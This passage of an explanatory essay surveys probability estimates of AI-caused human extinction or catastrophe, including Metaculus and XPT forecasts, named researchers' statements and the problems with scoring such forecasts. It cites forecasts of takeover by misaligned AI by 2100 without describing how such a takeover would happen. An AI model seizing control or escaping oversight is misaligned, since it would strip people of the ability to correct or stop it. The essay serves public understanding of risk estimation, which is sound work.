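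Metaculus forecasts can also contradict each other. *Is it so much to ask* reports that one question gave a 0.3% chance of human extinction by 2100, while a series of others implied a 12% chance that the population would fall by more than 95%. A commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* explains that different users answer each question, so nobody has to make the answers agree.

Forecasters also disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe would be to kill all or nearly all of humanity. In Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019), users gave a 45% chance that an AI catastrophe, if one happened, would kill at least 95% of humanity. In the XPT, the AI experts' median for extinction by 2030 was 6% of their median for catastrophe, and the superforecasters' was 1% of theirs. Extinction is a stricter test than the death of 95%, but the estimates are so far apart that it is unsafe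 to infer the risk of extinction from the risk of catastrophe.

### Statements by named researchers

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). That statement doesn't specify a probability. Forlini (2026) objected in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon hadn't explained what people were supposed to do about it. Coxon's post introduced millions of people to the odds that AI researchers discuss, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Jensen Huang, who has an interest in the matter because his company, Nvidia, sells AI chips, called for a more grounded discussion (Tangermann, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Promises Not to Kill Everybody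 Before 2030*).

An estimate for 2030 came in November from Nikola Jurkovic, an AI safety researcher whose warning Deccan Chronicle covered in *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026). "Risk to humanity" is vague, and the article's summary mentions threats to survival, critical infrastructure and livelihoods, which are very different outcomes.

Most other well-known estimates cover ten years. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone in that time at more than 10%. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that this was his personal view and that he considers the risk from current models low. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate", but said nobody knows how to estimate the chance. Nate Soares of MIRI said on a podcast that it was above 50%, as Mint's *‘I don't save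 for retirement now’* reports. Business Today's *‘AI could end humanity in...’* notes that most researchers put it lower.

How much of a ten-year risk falls before 2031 depends on how the hazard changes.

| Chance of extinction within ten years | First four years, constant hazard | First four years, hazard doubling every year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.1% | 0.15% |
| 50% | 24% | 1.0% |

If the yearly risk rises over time, most of the total risk falls after 2030. Someone who starts from Hinton's 10% and believes that the risk keeps doubling as more developers join should expect very little of that 10% this decade. But if superintelligence arrives in 2028 and the danger is greatest just afterwards, most of the ten-year risk could fall before 2031. The three men's figures do not show which pattern is right.

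### Why the numbers deserve little trust

AI has never caused an existential catastrophe, so forecasters have to compare it with something else. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) collects such comparisons. One is based on what humans did to other species, and gives estimates of the share of the world's resources that a newly superintelligent species would control. These estimates range from less than one in ten billion to 50%. Their weighted arithmetic mean is 6%, but their weighted geometric mean is 0.014%, over 400 times lower. The two differ so much because the largest estimates have the most influence on an arithmetic mean, while a single tiny estimate can sharply lower a geometric mean.

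Forecasts of takeover and of extinction aren't interchangeable either, a point made in the discussion of *AGI catastrophe and takeover*. Samotsvety, a group of 13 forecasters, gave a 25% chance of takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. The XPT superforecasters gave 2.13% for the same date, but they were forecasting mass death, so part of the gap may come from the different questions.

Survival to the end of 2030 would not alone be good evidence that the risk had been low, because anyone who checks the forecasts in January 2031 will find that humanity survived, whatever the risk had been. Survival would be weak evidence even to an outside observer whom the catastrophe could not affect. If that observer began by considering a 10% risk and a 0.01% risk equally likely, seeing humanity survive would raise their confidence in the lower figure only from 50% to 53%.

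The usual ways of rewarding accuracy also fail because a forecaster can't collect a prize after everyone has died, so someone who cares only about prizes should report a probability of zero. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warned before the XPT that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback comes slowly and good short-term indicators are hard to find. Reciprocal scoring avoids the long wait, but it rewards forecasters for predicting other people's forecasts, which may all be wrong.

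The people who answer are not a random sample either. People who fear extinction are more likely to work on AI safety, and those who find the idea silly are more likely to ignore a survey about it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to learn about them, and a survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations.

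### Two meanings of "justified"

A probability is justified as a best estimate only if the evidence would lead a careful person who began undecided to a similar number. Hinton's 10%, for example, could be sincere and sensible without meeting this standard, since he says that nobody knows how to make the estimate.

"Justified" can also mean that the probability is high enough to act on, which requires a much less precise estimate. Consider a hypothetical $10 billion programme that would cut the risk of extinction this decade by a tenth. If the risk is 0.02%, as the XPT experts estimated, it would save 160,000 of the world's 8 billion people on average, at a cost of about $62,500 per life. If the risk is one in a million, as the superforecasters estimated, it would save 800, at $12.5 million each, which is close to what American regulators have been willing to spend to prevent a death. Counting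 future generations, which this calculation leaves out, would make the programme look better.

The XPT participants reasoned similarly. Despite their low estimates, both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among existential risks. After the tournament, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when they imagined dividing $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on these risks. Hadshar suggests that they thought AI risk was underfunded at the time, even though they considered nuclear war a bigger danger overall.

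A high probability of catastrophe doesn't justify a measure unless the measure would reduce the risk. If nothing could reduce an 11% risk, $10 billion spent on it would be wasted. A rule that drove developers into secrecy could even increase the risk. Before he called for a slower pace, Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that much stronger government action would need better evidence of imminent, concrete danger. He also wanted the danger to be specific enough for governments to write rules that had a chance of addressing it.
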